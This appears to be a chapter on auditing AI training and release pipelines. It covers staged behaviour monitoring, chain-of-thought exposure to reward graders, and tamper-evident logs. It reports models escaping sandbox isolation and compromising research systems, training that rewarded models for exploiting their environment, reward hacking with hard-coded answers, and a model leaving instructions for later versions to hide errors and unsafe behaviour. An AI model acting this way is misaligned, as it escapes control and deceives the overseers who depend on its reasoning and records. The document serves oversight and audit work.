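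OpenAI controls the volume in its behaviour monitoring by working in stages, each of which uses more resources than the last. According to Diario TI, a language model reviews an agent's recent conversation and actions, then an investigating agent can read the whole history and run code. For sensitive work, an automated investigation then compares that history with network logs to determine whether to alert a person. An auditor of release records could copy the last step by having the audit program search the job scheduler for a missing evaluation before it opens an exception.

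### How often to run a test

If a test runs at fixed intervals and violations occur at random times, the test flags a violation after half an interval on average and a full interval at most. The average delay is therefore six months for a yearly test, three and a half days for a weekly one, and 12 hours for a daily one. The midnight test would flag version 13 after 13 hours, but if nobody opened the exception until Monday at 9:00, users would have had the unevaluated model for 70 hours. Hourly tests would shorten that by at most 13 hours, while having someone on call at weekends could shorten it by more than 50.

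The IIA advises auditors to base test frequency on the level of risk, the process's cycle and how closely management already monitors it. Its examples include daily tests for duplicate invoices, a payroll test every pay period and quarterly scans for missing software updates. A model developer might test release approvals at every promotion, compare the tracker with the job scheduler each night, and check the list of people authorised to open weights files once a month. The 30-minute alert rule needs a test every few minutes.

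Testing too early can create false exceptions. If the job scheduler delivers its log at midnight, an hourly test that relies on that log will report missing evaluations all day, until the log arrives. The program should wait until each source has delivered its records for the period, or mark the result as provisional.

Testing on every event has a different weakness, because the event may take a long time to arrive. When training its most capable models, OpenAI checks an agent's behaviour at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, so a long turn could go unchecked for hours. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. The limits for alerting and pausing allow another hour, so an act that starts just after one check could continue for 90 minutes even if OpenAI meets every limit and the next check detects the problem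 immediately.

### Trying a new rule on old records

Before running a new test on live records, the auditor can run it on the past year's records to see how many exceptions to expect and whether the test finds known deviations. The test should use only records that existed on the date being tested. If a model was released in March without a required evaluation and someone added the evaluation in June, a test that includes the June entry will pass the March release when it should have failed.

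An auditor who adjusts a rule until it catches last year's known failures learns little about how well it will catch future ones. A better test is to adjust the rule on records from January to June, then count its hits and false exceptions from July to December without changing it further. Even this overestimates the rule's performance if the auditor already knows what happened in the second half of the year.

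OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it replayed the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the expanded monitoring system, which in the replay raised its alert about 30 minutes after the sandbox escape.

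This was the company's own retrospective test, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The monitors may do worse on an unfamiliar incident. A replay of bad behaviour can't measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every agent would have done at least as well. OpenAI's post also covers simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. The traffic audits would be the better source for a false-alarm rate.

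The replay tested what the models did, while a process compliance audit tests whether people and systems carried out the required steps. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no active monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the incident began. If a rule had required monitors, a query over the job scheduler could have flagged their absence when the first evaluation started, before any model escaped.

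A replay also can't show whether people would have acted on the alert in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, which OpenAI traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when their intended tools didn't work. The live incident in September, when a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, is better evidence of how people respond. Diario TI reports that OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

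### One exception from flag to finding

The IIA's procedure has four steps: review the exceptions, find the root cause, recommend a remedy, and track management's plan until someone has carried it out. For version 13, it might go as follows:

| Time | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 00:00 | The program runs Test 1 | It opens an exception for e7c2… |
| Saturday, 09:00 | Checks the data | The scheduler shows no evaluation job that loaded e7c2…, under any name |
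| Saturday, 09:40 | Checks the rule | Friday's version had no exemption for small changes |
| Saturday, 10:30 | Asks the people involved | Okafor confirms the fine-tuning; Lindqvist had relied on Wednesday's scores |
| Saturday, 11:00 | Confirms the deviation | The release manager restores the last version with a valid evaluation |

The auditor checks the data first because a missing or late record is a common and harmless cause of exceptions. The auditor talks to staff later, when there are specific facts to ask about. If the danger to users were greater, the release manager could withdraw the model at 9:00 and restore it if the exception proved false.

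Suppose Moreau evaluates e7c2… on Monday and the scores are as good as Wednesday's. The finding is still a deviation because the developer released the model without knowing those scores. The good scores belong in the audit report as evidence of how much harm the failure did.

The root cause may lie in the control's design, its execution or both. Here the rule was clear, but the process had no step to tell Lindqvist that the weights had changed. To fix this, the ticketing system should insert the current digest and cancel an approval if the digest changes. The plan needs a named owner and a due date. The auditor then tests a few changed checkpoints to see whether the system cancels their approvals, and searches the past year for other releases with the same fault.

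Other exceptions lead the auditor to correct the rule. Suppose the program flags version 14, and the auditor finds that an engineer had only saved the evaluated weights in another file format. The auditor loads both files and confirms that every weight is identical. A corrected rule could accept a new digest if a conversion record links it to an evaluated one and a program has confirmed that all the weights match. Accepting every file with a conversion record would let through compressed models whose behaviour may have changed. Before using the new rule, the auditor checks on old records that it passes version 14 and still flags version 13.

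Confirmed failures can also lead to new tests. *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing* proposes using software to derive rules from confirmed errors, then updating existing filters or adding new ones. A model developer with only a few deviations a year would do better to have a person write each new rule, because software could easily mistake a coincidence for a pattern, such as two failures both happening on a Friday.

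Some exceptions will remain undecided because a record is missing or a person has left the company. The auditor should keep them open or report them as undecided, since closing them as false positives would make the control look better than the evidence supports. A second query can list exceptions that have had no owner for more than a day, to help catch alerts that staff have ignored.

### Who may suppress a test

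A test sometimes has to be suspended temporarily. During a move to a new registry, for example, it may flag every model because the old evaluation records haven't been transferred yet. Engineers will want to switch it off, and they may be right that the exceptions are false. But the people whose work a test examines shouldn't be able to suspend it, and neither should a manager who needs a release to go ahead.

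In one workable arrangement, anyone can request a suppression, but an auditor must approve it, and a second auditor must agree if the test covers the most capable models. The suppression entry records the reason, the affected digests and an expiry date. During the suppression, the program still runs the test and stores the results but sends no notifications. When the suppression expires, the auditor reviews anything the test flagged while it was active. Suppression entries need the same protection as the other logs, including an administrator outside the team under audit.

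Changing a threshold can have the same effect as a suppression. If someone raises the clock tolerance in Test 2 from two minutes to two hours, the test still runs every night but reports almost nothing. Threshold changes should therefore go through the same approval as suppressions. The auditor should tell the board how many suppressions are active, how long they have lasted and how many exceptions they cover, because zero reported exceptions means little if half the tests were suppressed.

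### When management adopts the test

Audited teams tend to want to run useful tests themselves. After seeing version 13 flagged on a Saturday, the release team may want to run Test 1 as a gate before each promotion. The IIA allows auditors to hand a test over to management, but warns that auditors become less objective if they take ownership of management's monitoring.

If the audit team maintains the gate, decides on overrides and fixes its faults, it takes on part of the release process and ends up checking its own work. It then has a reason to overlook mistakes in the gate, and no one independent is left to find them. The release team should therefore own the code, the thresholds and the override decisions. Auditors can explain how their test worked, but someone who didn't write that test should audit the gate.

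Once the gate blocks every promotion without an evaluation, Test 1 should find almost nothing except bypasses and faults in the gate. The auditors can then run it less often and spend the time saved on planted violations, overrides and changes to the gate's settings.

In a case from the IIA's guide, auditors at an unnamed company compared the settings of its automated controls with those at the last full audit, and retested only controls that had changed or otherwise needed it. They could accept 58% of the controls without new tests. Although the other 42% still needed a test, the hours spent on testing fell by 94% in a year, from 6,300 to 352. This may be partly because management did some of the retesting through its own monitoring. If so, the drop in hours overstates the saving to the company.

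## A worked case: reasoning text exposed to training rewards

A reward function, the program that scores a model's attempts during training, should not receive the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer or action. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they accidentally broke this rule while training their models. A program can check every attempt for breaches if the developer logs the right fields, but both companies trained several models before they noticed theirs.

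### Why the reward should not depend on the reasoning

Reinforcement learning makes the text of a model's high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call an attempt at a task an episode or a trajectory. An environment combines a set of tasks with the tools the model may use and a reward function. Some reward functions are ordinary code that, for example, runs tests on a program the model has written. Others use a grader, a language model that reads a transcript and scores it.

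Suppose a model is asked to repair a program. It writes in its reasoning that it can't find the fault and will hard-code the expected answers, and then does so. A grader that sees only the finished program may be fooled and give it 9 out of 10, while one that also reads the reasoning may give it 2. Further training can raise the lower score by teaching the model either to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it. In the second case, the developer loses evidence it may need later when checking the reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

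A reward function that doesn't take the reasoning as input still affects it, because reasoning that leads to good answers becomes more common. But it doesn't directly reward reasoning for merely looking innocent.

Reasoning text is an incomplete record even when it isn't exposed to training rewards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, cites studies in which models left unflattering information out of their reasoning. Anthropic therefore relies on the weaker claim that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

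### The fields that would reveal a breach

An ordinary run record would not reveal this fault. It typically contains the settings and the average reward, and the average can rise whether or not the reward function sees the reasoning. The auditor needs a record of what the reward function received in individual episodes, such as this invented one:

| Field | Value | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
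| Environment and version | office-tasks, 14 | Locates the fault |
| Training step | 8,200 | Dates the fault |
| Reasoning text | "The March file is missing, so I'll invent the totals" | Text that should stay hidden |
| Output | A completed spreadsheet | Text the reward function may see |
| Digest of the reward code | 4be9… | Identifies the program that gave the score |
| Exact input to the reward function | Task, reasoning and output | Reveals the breach |
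| Reward | 0.2 | Helps to measure the effect |

The test searches the input for text that could only have come from the reasoning:

```
for each logged episode e:
    hidden = 50-character passages of e.reasoning
             that are not in e.task or e.output
    if any passage in hidden appears in e.reward_input:
        report e.environment, e.reward_code, e.step
```

The second line of the definition prevents false exceptions, because models often repeat part of their reasoning in the answer. The test would miss reasoning that a grader receives only as a summary. It also needs a shorter passage length for very short reasoning.

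A setting such as "include_reasoning = false" is weaker evidence than the input itself, because the fault may be in the code that should apply the setting. Keeping every input from a large training run could be expensive, so the developer could run the test as it scores each episode, store the result, and keep the full input only for a random sample.

### Anthropic's three cases

The earliest case concerns Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) wrote in a pilot report on sabotage risk that its training of Opus 4 and the model's predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, had included some pressure that probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against such pressure, so an audit of operating effectiveness would have found no deviation. Anthropic said it had moved away from the practice in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

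METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report and sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). One assumption was that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic first indicated that such pressure on the model's chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic attributed the confusion to internal miscommunications.

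METR also tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. Anthropic's first answer had proved unreliable even though the company had agreed to the review, and the follow-up question helped because it made someone investigate.

Anthropic has publicly stated a practice that an auditor could test. On December 5, 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's evaluations, to clarify that it still did not train on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

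The next model in the series, Opus 4.6, accidentally broke with that practice. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research cites the model's system card, which attributes the exposure of reasoning to the training signal to a technical error. Redwood says the error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

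In April 2026, Anthropic reported a second, much larger error. Reward code had had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The faulty environments involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score responses by learned preferences.

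The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood later gave the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic's report gives it only for Mythos Preview. The shares could differ because an environment may supply many episodes for one model and few for another, so an auditor should ask for a separate count for each model.

Opus 4.6 was therefore trained with two independent faults of the same kind. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the first, at least enough to rule out exposing reasoning again. Searching every environment for the same fault might have found the second before it reached Mythos Preview.

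Anthropic reviewed environments before training. It says it looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, and for mismatches between instructions and rewards. The review caught many faults but not all. A review with those aims could easily pass an environment that scores the right behaviour but also sends the grader the model's reasoning text.

Writing from outside Anthropic, Redwood speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for exposed reasoning. It guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough for a process that caught most such environments before use. Redwood also accepts that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its risk assessments, and does not consider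 the incidents representative of the company's safety work.

Reasoning can also affect training through routes outside the disclosed errors. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, after applying filters that could read the reasoning. If such a filter discards transcripts with worrying reasoning, the new model learns from cleaner examples even if no reward function is involved. Some of those earlier models also had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. For an auditor to trace these influences, the lineage has to include the data filters and the models that supplied the transcripts.

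### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built an automated system to detect training on the chain of thought and ran it over earlier training runs. The scan found breaches in part of the training of several recent models, where graders had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

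Redwood had previously praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. It had noticed that OpenAI's models readily described their intention to misbehave, and had heard that people at the company were working hard to protect the reasoning. Both were reasonable grounds for optimism, but neither came from examining what the graders had received.

A scan of old runs is possible only if the developer has kept enough information to reconstruct the graders' inputs. Its results also need a clear denominator. Redwood could not tell how much of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning belonged to the portion with exposed reasoning, so it cautiously assumed that the 1.5% was a share of all the model's reinforcement learning. If it was a share of a portion that made up a fifth of training, the overall share would be 0.3%. An audit report can avoid this ambiguity by giving both the number of affected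 episodes and the total number of episodes.

### How many episodes to inspect

Redwood suggests a manual check that needs no new software. Someone reads the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes. The sampling formula used earlier for promotions gives these chances:

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance of finding one in 100 | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
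| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (first error in Opus 4.6, at most) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Someone who read 100 inputs and knew to look for reasoning text would almost certainly have found the larger Anthropic error. Even a sample of several thousand would probably have missed the smaller one, so only an automated test of every episode could be expected to find it.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws each episode independently from the whole training run. Exposure errors cluster because the fault is usually in the code of particular environments. Suppose 8% of equally large environments have the fault, and the auditor reads 20 episodes from each of five randomly chosen environments. The sample still has 100 episodes, but the chance of including a faulty environment is only 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%.

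Because the exposure clusters by environment, an auditor can also read one episode from each environment to find any that always expose the reasoning, however few episodes they contribute. Finding an environment that exposes it only under certain conditions, such as when a tool fails, requires reading more than one episode.

Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose a fault affected 0.01% of all episodes, all in the last hundredth of training. Then 1% of the episodes in that stretch would be exposed, and a sample of 100 of them would have a 63% chance of finding the fault. Redwood recommends concentrating some of the auditing on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

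Sampling works less well before the first large run, because the developer may not yet have a representative set of environments to sample from. But it can still protect the next model. In Anthropic's case, a check after Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 might have kept the larger error out of Mythos Preview.

### Altering only the chain of thought

Redwood also proposes an automated test that can run at scale. The test takes a random episode, changes only the reasoning, and reruns the reward function. If the reward changes, the scoring depends on the reasoning.

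For ordinary code that always gives the same result, one comparison per episode can be enough. A grader may give different scores to the same transcript, so the program has to measure this variation first. Suppose a grader's scores on a ten-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The program grades the original 20 times and the altered version 20 times, and the averages are 7.1 and 6.2. The standard error of the difference is

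0.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.16,

so a gap of 0.9 is far too large to be chance.

The test's result depends on how the reasoning is altered. Replacing it with random words might lower the score because the transcript looks broken. Replacing one harmless sentence with another might have no effect, even if the grader would penalize an admission of cheating. A good test therefore includes cases that insert the kind of admission the developer wants to remain visible and leave the output unchanged.

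The alteration test can catch leaks that a search of the logged input misses, such as reward code that reads the reasoning from a separate file. But it is poor at detecting weak effects. Redwood considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but shifts its score by one point in 1% of cases, an average shift of 0.01 points. With the same variation as before, the program would need about 20,000 gradings of each version to reduce the standard error to 0.005 points. Searching the input would find the exposure in one episode, because it checks whether the grader received the reasoning, not whether the reasoning changed the score. If the rule is that reward functions must not have access to the chain of thought, the input search should determine compliance, and the alteration test can help estimate how much a breach mattered.

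### Whether the models became harder to monitor

OpenAI's scan showed which training runs had exposed the reasoning to graders, and how often. It could not show whether the models had learned to hide anything, because compliance with a safety rule does not determine whether a model is safe. OpenAI investigated possible concealment separately.

OpenAI compared a grader that could read the reasoning with one that could not. According to Redwood, the two agreed about as often as two graders that could not read it and had slightly different prompts. OpenAI also used its monitorability score, which measures how well a reader of the chain of thought can work out what a model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training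 of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied training pressure to the reasoning and looked for changes in several of its properties, but did not find them. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than any affected released model had. OpenAI has published datasets and code for its monitorability tests, so outsiders can check part of the measurement, but some tests rely on private or restricted data.

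Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence ruled out a large, easily measured effect, but he still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

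His example shows how such a change could go undetected by both of OpenAI's main checks. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 trajectories per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The two graders would agree on almost all trajectories. The monitorability score might not change either, since the model's reasoning on every other subject would stay the same. Yet over a long training run, the model could learn to leave the goal out of its reasoning.

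OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories to know that the model never mentioned such goals. The reviewer expects that even in the bad case, the reasoning would still usually reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that a model has dangerous goals.

The amount of training makes small effects hard to dismiss. Redwood supposes that the graders might differ in 1% of cases without OpenAI's comparison detecting it. If the run contained ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which is Redwood's guess, 1% of 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens. Outside readers can't do this calculation properly because the size of the run is commercially sensitive. OpenAI's experiments show that some properties of reasoning withstand considerable pressure, but rare mentions of a bad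 motive might disappear faster than the properties OpenAI tested.

The evidence is also more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood still found the published case "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people.

Anthropic has published less about the effect of its own errors. It says it does not know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it considers it plausible that the exposure affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one reassuring test, the model solved mathematics problems equally well when its reasoning was replaced with a paraphrase. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, the wording carried no hidden information that the model needed. The test provides little evidence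 about whether the model leaves bad motives out of its reasoning.

Other results are suggestive but have too many possible causes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes an evaluation in which a model must complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 referred to the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. A drop like this would be expected if training had taught the model to be discreet, but the two models also differed in many other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5 reports that its reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, but longer training or a different mix of tasks might also explain this change.

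Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's. It suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, so training on the output changes the reasoning too. If that is right, an input search could find no exposed episodes even though the reasoning had become less informative.

Redwood would like OpenAI to narrow the uncertainty about its models by repeating its experiments, this time testing for rare admissions of bad motives. It also asks for the average difference between the rewards from graders that can see the reasoning and graders that can't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. That ratio would directly estimate how much of the training signal came from the reasoning. A developer that logs the graders' exact inputs could compute the ratio for any past run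 by removing the reasoning from a sample of those inputs and grading the episodes again.

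## Protecting the logs and relying on them as evidence

When a developer removes the reasoning from stored grader inputs and grades the episodes again, the result is informative only if the stored inputs match what the grader originally received. Every test in the audit similarly depends on accurate records. If someone changes a record after the pipeline writes it, the audit program reads the changed version and may pass a release that should have failed.

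### How a log goes wrong

Suppose on Friday at 15:20 someone wants version 13 of "assistant" to pass that night's tests. They could open a new run in the tracker, enter the digest e7c2…, copy in Wednesday's scores and set the finishing time to Thursday at 23:00. The tracker would accept all of it. Comparing the tracker with the job scheduler's log would expose the false entry, unless the same person can edit that log too.

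Administrators can alter the logs in ways that users cannot. They can run an MLflow command that permanently removes runs that users have marked as deleted. With the password to the tracker's database, they can also change a parameter, which the server prevents anyone else from overwriting.

Most damage to logs is probably less deliberate. A clean-up script removes old runs to save space, or an engineer corrects a tag and loses the previous value. The main failures are these:

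| Failure | Example | Who can usually cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A clean-up script removes last year's evaluations | Users, and administrators for good |
| Later edit | A review tag changes from "failed" to "passed" | Anyone with write access |
| False time | A script gives Monday for an evaluation on Thursday | Whoever wrote the script |
| Shared account | "release-bot" promotes a model | Everyone who has its credentials |
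| Audited administrator | The platform team edits the tracker's database | A few people, who may leave no trace |

The last failure is the hardest to deal with. If the team that runs the tracker also trains or releases models, its members can edit a record and then edit the log of who edited it.

Software flaws can also let people who aren't administrators change records. Since 2023, security researchers have published several flaws in MLflow. Some let a person without an account read or overwrite files on the server. Another let strangers create an account even though the server required a login, and others let a harmful model file run code on the machine that loaded it. MLflow's maintainers have fixed many of these flaws in later versions, and a server on a private network is less exposed. An auditor should still ask which version the developer ran during the audit period and how soon it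 installed each fix. Until the auditor has those answers, they can't assume that only administrators could have changed a record.

### Separate custody and write-once storage

Separate custody means sending a copy of every record to a store that the audited team doesn't control. Internal audit or a security group that has no part in releases could run the store. The tracker, registry and scheduler send each event as it happens, with credentials that let them add records but not change or delete them. If a tag later changes from "failed" to "passed", the store has both values.

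The store also adds its own timestamp when a record arrives. The invented evaluation above would arrive on Friday at 15:20, more than 16 hours after it supposedly finished. The delay gives the auditor a reason to look for the job, but it doesn't prove fraud, since a network fault could have held up the message.

A copy protects only the records that reach the store. With a nightly export, someone has up to a day to alter a record before it is copied, and could also switch the export off. Each source should therefore number its events, so that a missing number shows a gap, and send a short signal every minute even when nothing has happened.

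The store has its own administrators, and write-once storage limits what they can do. When the program saves a file, the storage service locks it for a fixed period. Products differ in how firm the lock is. In the "governance" mode of Amazon's service, users with a special permission can still delete a file early. In its "compliance" mode, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a file early without closing the whole account. The auditor should check both the mode and the length of the lock. If the lock lasts 90 days, January's evaluations are unprotected by May and could be changed or deleted before an audit in December.

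OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend write-once storage accounts for the company's agent transcripts, according to The Indian Express, so that nobody edits them by accident and incident investigators can rely on them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They are recommendations, so an auditor would still have to check whether OpenAI stores its own transcripts this way.

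Plain-text transcripts are cheap to store. Redwood Research guesses that one large training run comes to ten trillion tokens, which would take up about 40 terabytes at four bytes each. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $800 a month. Screenshots from tasks in which a model operates a computer would take far more space. Personal data is a more serious problem than price, because a developer can't keep a promise to delete a user's conversation while the file is locked. The developer can encrypt each user's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes the data unreadable without changing the locked file.

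### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Storage locks depend on a provider's promise. A hash chain lets an auditor detect changes by calculation, wherever the log is kept. The program computes a digest for each entry from the entry itself and the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry, H is a method such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of data. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. The invented digests below show what happens if someone replaces e7c2… with a41f… in the record of Thursday's fine-tuning:

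| Entry | Original chain | Chain after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation of a41f… finishes | 5c10… | 5c10… |
| 2. Fine-tuning saves e7c2… | 92ab… | 0f7d… |
| 3. Lindqvist signs off | d364… | 71ee… |
| 4. Registry promotes e7c2… | 18f9… | c02b… |

Every digest from the edited entry onwards is different. Deleting an entry or swapping two of them would have the same effect.

Someone who controls the whole log can still edit an entry and recompute the rest of the chain, which takes an ordinary computer seconds for a million entries. They can also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter, valid chain. The chain therefore adds little unless the program regularly sends the latest digest to someone outside the audited team. If internal audit receives it every hour, a person who edits an entry on Friday that was made before 21:00 on Thursday can't reproduce the digest sent at that time.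 Only entries made since the last hourly digest can still be rewritten without detection. Two auditors who hold digests for the same hour should compare them, in case the developer has kept a different chain for each.

To check one entry in a chain, an auditor needs all the entries after the last trusted digest. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The program computes a digest for each entry, joins the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until one digest remains, the root. With four entries, the root is

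r = H( H( H(e₁) ‖ H(e₂) ) ‖ H( H(e₃) ‖ H(e₄) ) ).

An auditor who holds r and wants to check e₃ needs only two more digests, H(e₄) and the one that covers e₁ and e₂ together. The auditor computes H(e₃), combines it with H(e₄), combines the result with the other digest, and checks whether the final digest equals r. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so proving that an entry is in a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries takes about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

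This suits a developer that wants to show an outsider one approval without handing over the whole registry. The developer has to add a random value to each entry before computing its digest. Otherwise, an outsider who receives H(e₄) and knows e₄ is either "approved" or "rejected" can compute both digests and see which matches.

A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Browser makers rely on such logs to monitor the certificates that identify websites. None of these proofs shows that a log is complete. The 20 digests establish that a particular evaluation is in the log, but to check that no evaluation with worse results exists, an auditor must also read the other entries and compare them with the scheduler's records.

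### Trusted timestamps and signed statements

A hash chain fixes the order in which entries reached the log, but not the time. To establish the time, the program can send an entry's digest, without the entry itself, to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the current time and signs the pair. The signature proves that the entry existed by that time, so nobody can write an evaluation record on Friday and get a timestamp from Thursday.

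The stamp gives only the latest time at which the record could have been written, but the digests in the record often give the earliest. Nobody could have known the digest e7c2… before the fine-tuning run saved the corresponding weights on Thursday at 20:05. Any record containing it must have been written after that, so a record that claims an evaluation of e7c2… on Wednesday is false, whichever clock supplied the time.

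Digital signatures are needed when people share accounts. A signer signs a text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text was signed with that private key and hasn't changed since. Two open projects use digital signatures for software and models.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, provides model signing software that signs a manifest of a model's files. The signer can use the company's own keys, or a service that ties the signature to a login, such as an employee's email address. Serving software can then reject weights that lack a valid signature from the release team.

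The in-toto framework verifies the steps that link files in a pipeline. The pipeline's owner signs a layout that states which steps must happen, whose keys may sign each one, and which files must pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the digests of its input and output files. For version 13, the layout could require that the weights entering promotion match the weights that entered evaluation. The evaluation record contains a41f… and the promotion record contains e7c2…, so the check would fail before release, even if every signer had recorded its own step accurately.

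| Defence | What it prevents or reveals | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate custody | Edits and deletions by the tracker's administrators | Changes before copying; a dishonest custodian |
| Write-once storage | Edits and deletions by the custodian | Changes after the lock expires |
| Hash chain, with digests sent outside | Changes to old entries or their order | Changes since the last digest went out |
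| Merkle tree, with the root sent outside | A substitute for an entry shown to an outsider | Entries that the developer left out of the tree |
| Trusted timestamp | A record created later than it claims | A false record stamped on the right day |
| Signature | A statement forged in someone else's name; swapped weights | A false statement by the key's owner; a stolen key |

These defences don't ensure that an entry was correct when it was recorded. Suppose a faulty script skips the 20 hardest questions and reports that the rate of harmful answers is 0.02, when the true rate is 0.11. Moreau signs the result, the authority stamps it, and the program chains it and locks it. Two years later, an auditor can prove that Moreau's key signed 0.02 on that Wednesday and that nobody has changed the number since. This protection may even mislead a reader who takes a valid signature as confirmation of the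 score. The auditor still has to check the score itself. When Moreau finds the fault, the correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one.

A good first step for most developers is to keep the logs in write-once storage under separate custody, which protects against clean-up scripts and overwritten tags as well as dishonest administrators. Auditors can test this by planting a dummy record and asking an administrator to delete it. The attempt should fail and trigger an alert to someone outside the administrator's team.

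### When AI agents run the pipeline

An agent that trains or evaluates models usually needs an account, and the quickest solution is to let it use the account of the person who started it. The log then shows "d.lindqvist" both when Lindqvist reads the scores and approves a release and when an agent does so while Lindqvist is asleep. Test 3, which checks that the approver didn't train the model, doesn't distinguish these cases either. If Okafor's agent fine-tuned the model under Okafor's account and another agent approved it under Lindqvist's, the test would pass even though no person had reviewed anything.

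An agent should have its own identity, with enough information to trace it:

| Field | With a borrowed account | With its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Account | d.lindqvist | agent-7731 |
| Started by | – | d.lindqvist |
| Weights behind the agent | – | 9d55… |
| Task | – | "Summarise the evaluation of e7c2…" |
| Action | Approve version 13 | Approve version 13 |

The second record reveals an exception, because the agent was assigned to summarise but gave an approval. Where a human must make the decision, the ticketing system can require the reviewer to touch a physical security key, which an agent can't do. Auditors can also use the digest of the agent's weights to check whether the agent is related to the model it approved. If 9d55… is the same model as e7c2… or an ancestor of it, the developer has let a model judge itself or its successor. A policy on independent approval should state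 whether that is allowed.

An agent that can write to a log can also alter the evidence about itself. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an OpenAI finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Leaving instructions is not the same as editing a log, but a model that leaves such instructions shouldn't have write access to the records that investigators will use.

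The recorder should therefore run where the agent has no access. An agent that can run commands on the machine storing its transcript may be able to edit the file. If the inference servers write the transcript instead, the agent can affect only its own words and actions, which the servers record as they occur. A strict version would fail closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does. The servers would send no further output until the storage service confirmed that it had saved the previous step. This would slow the agent slightly.

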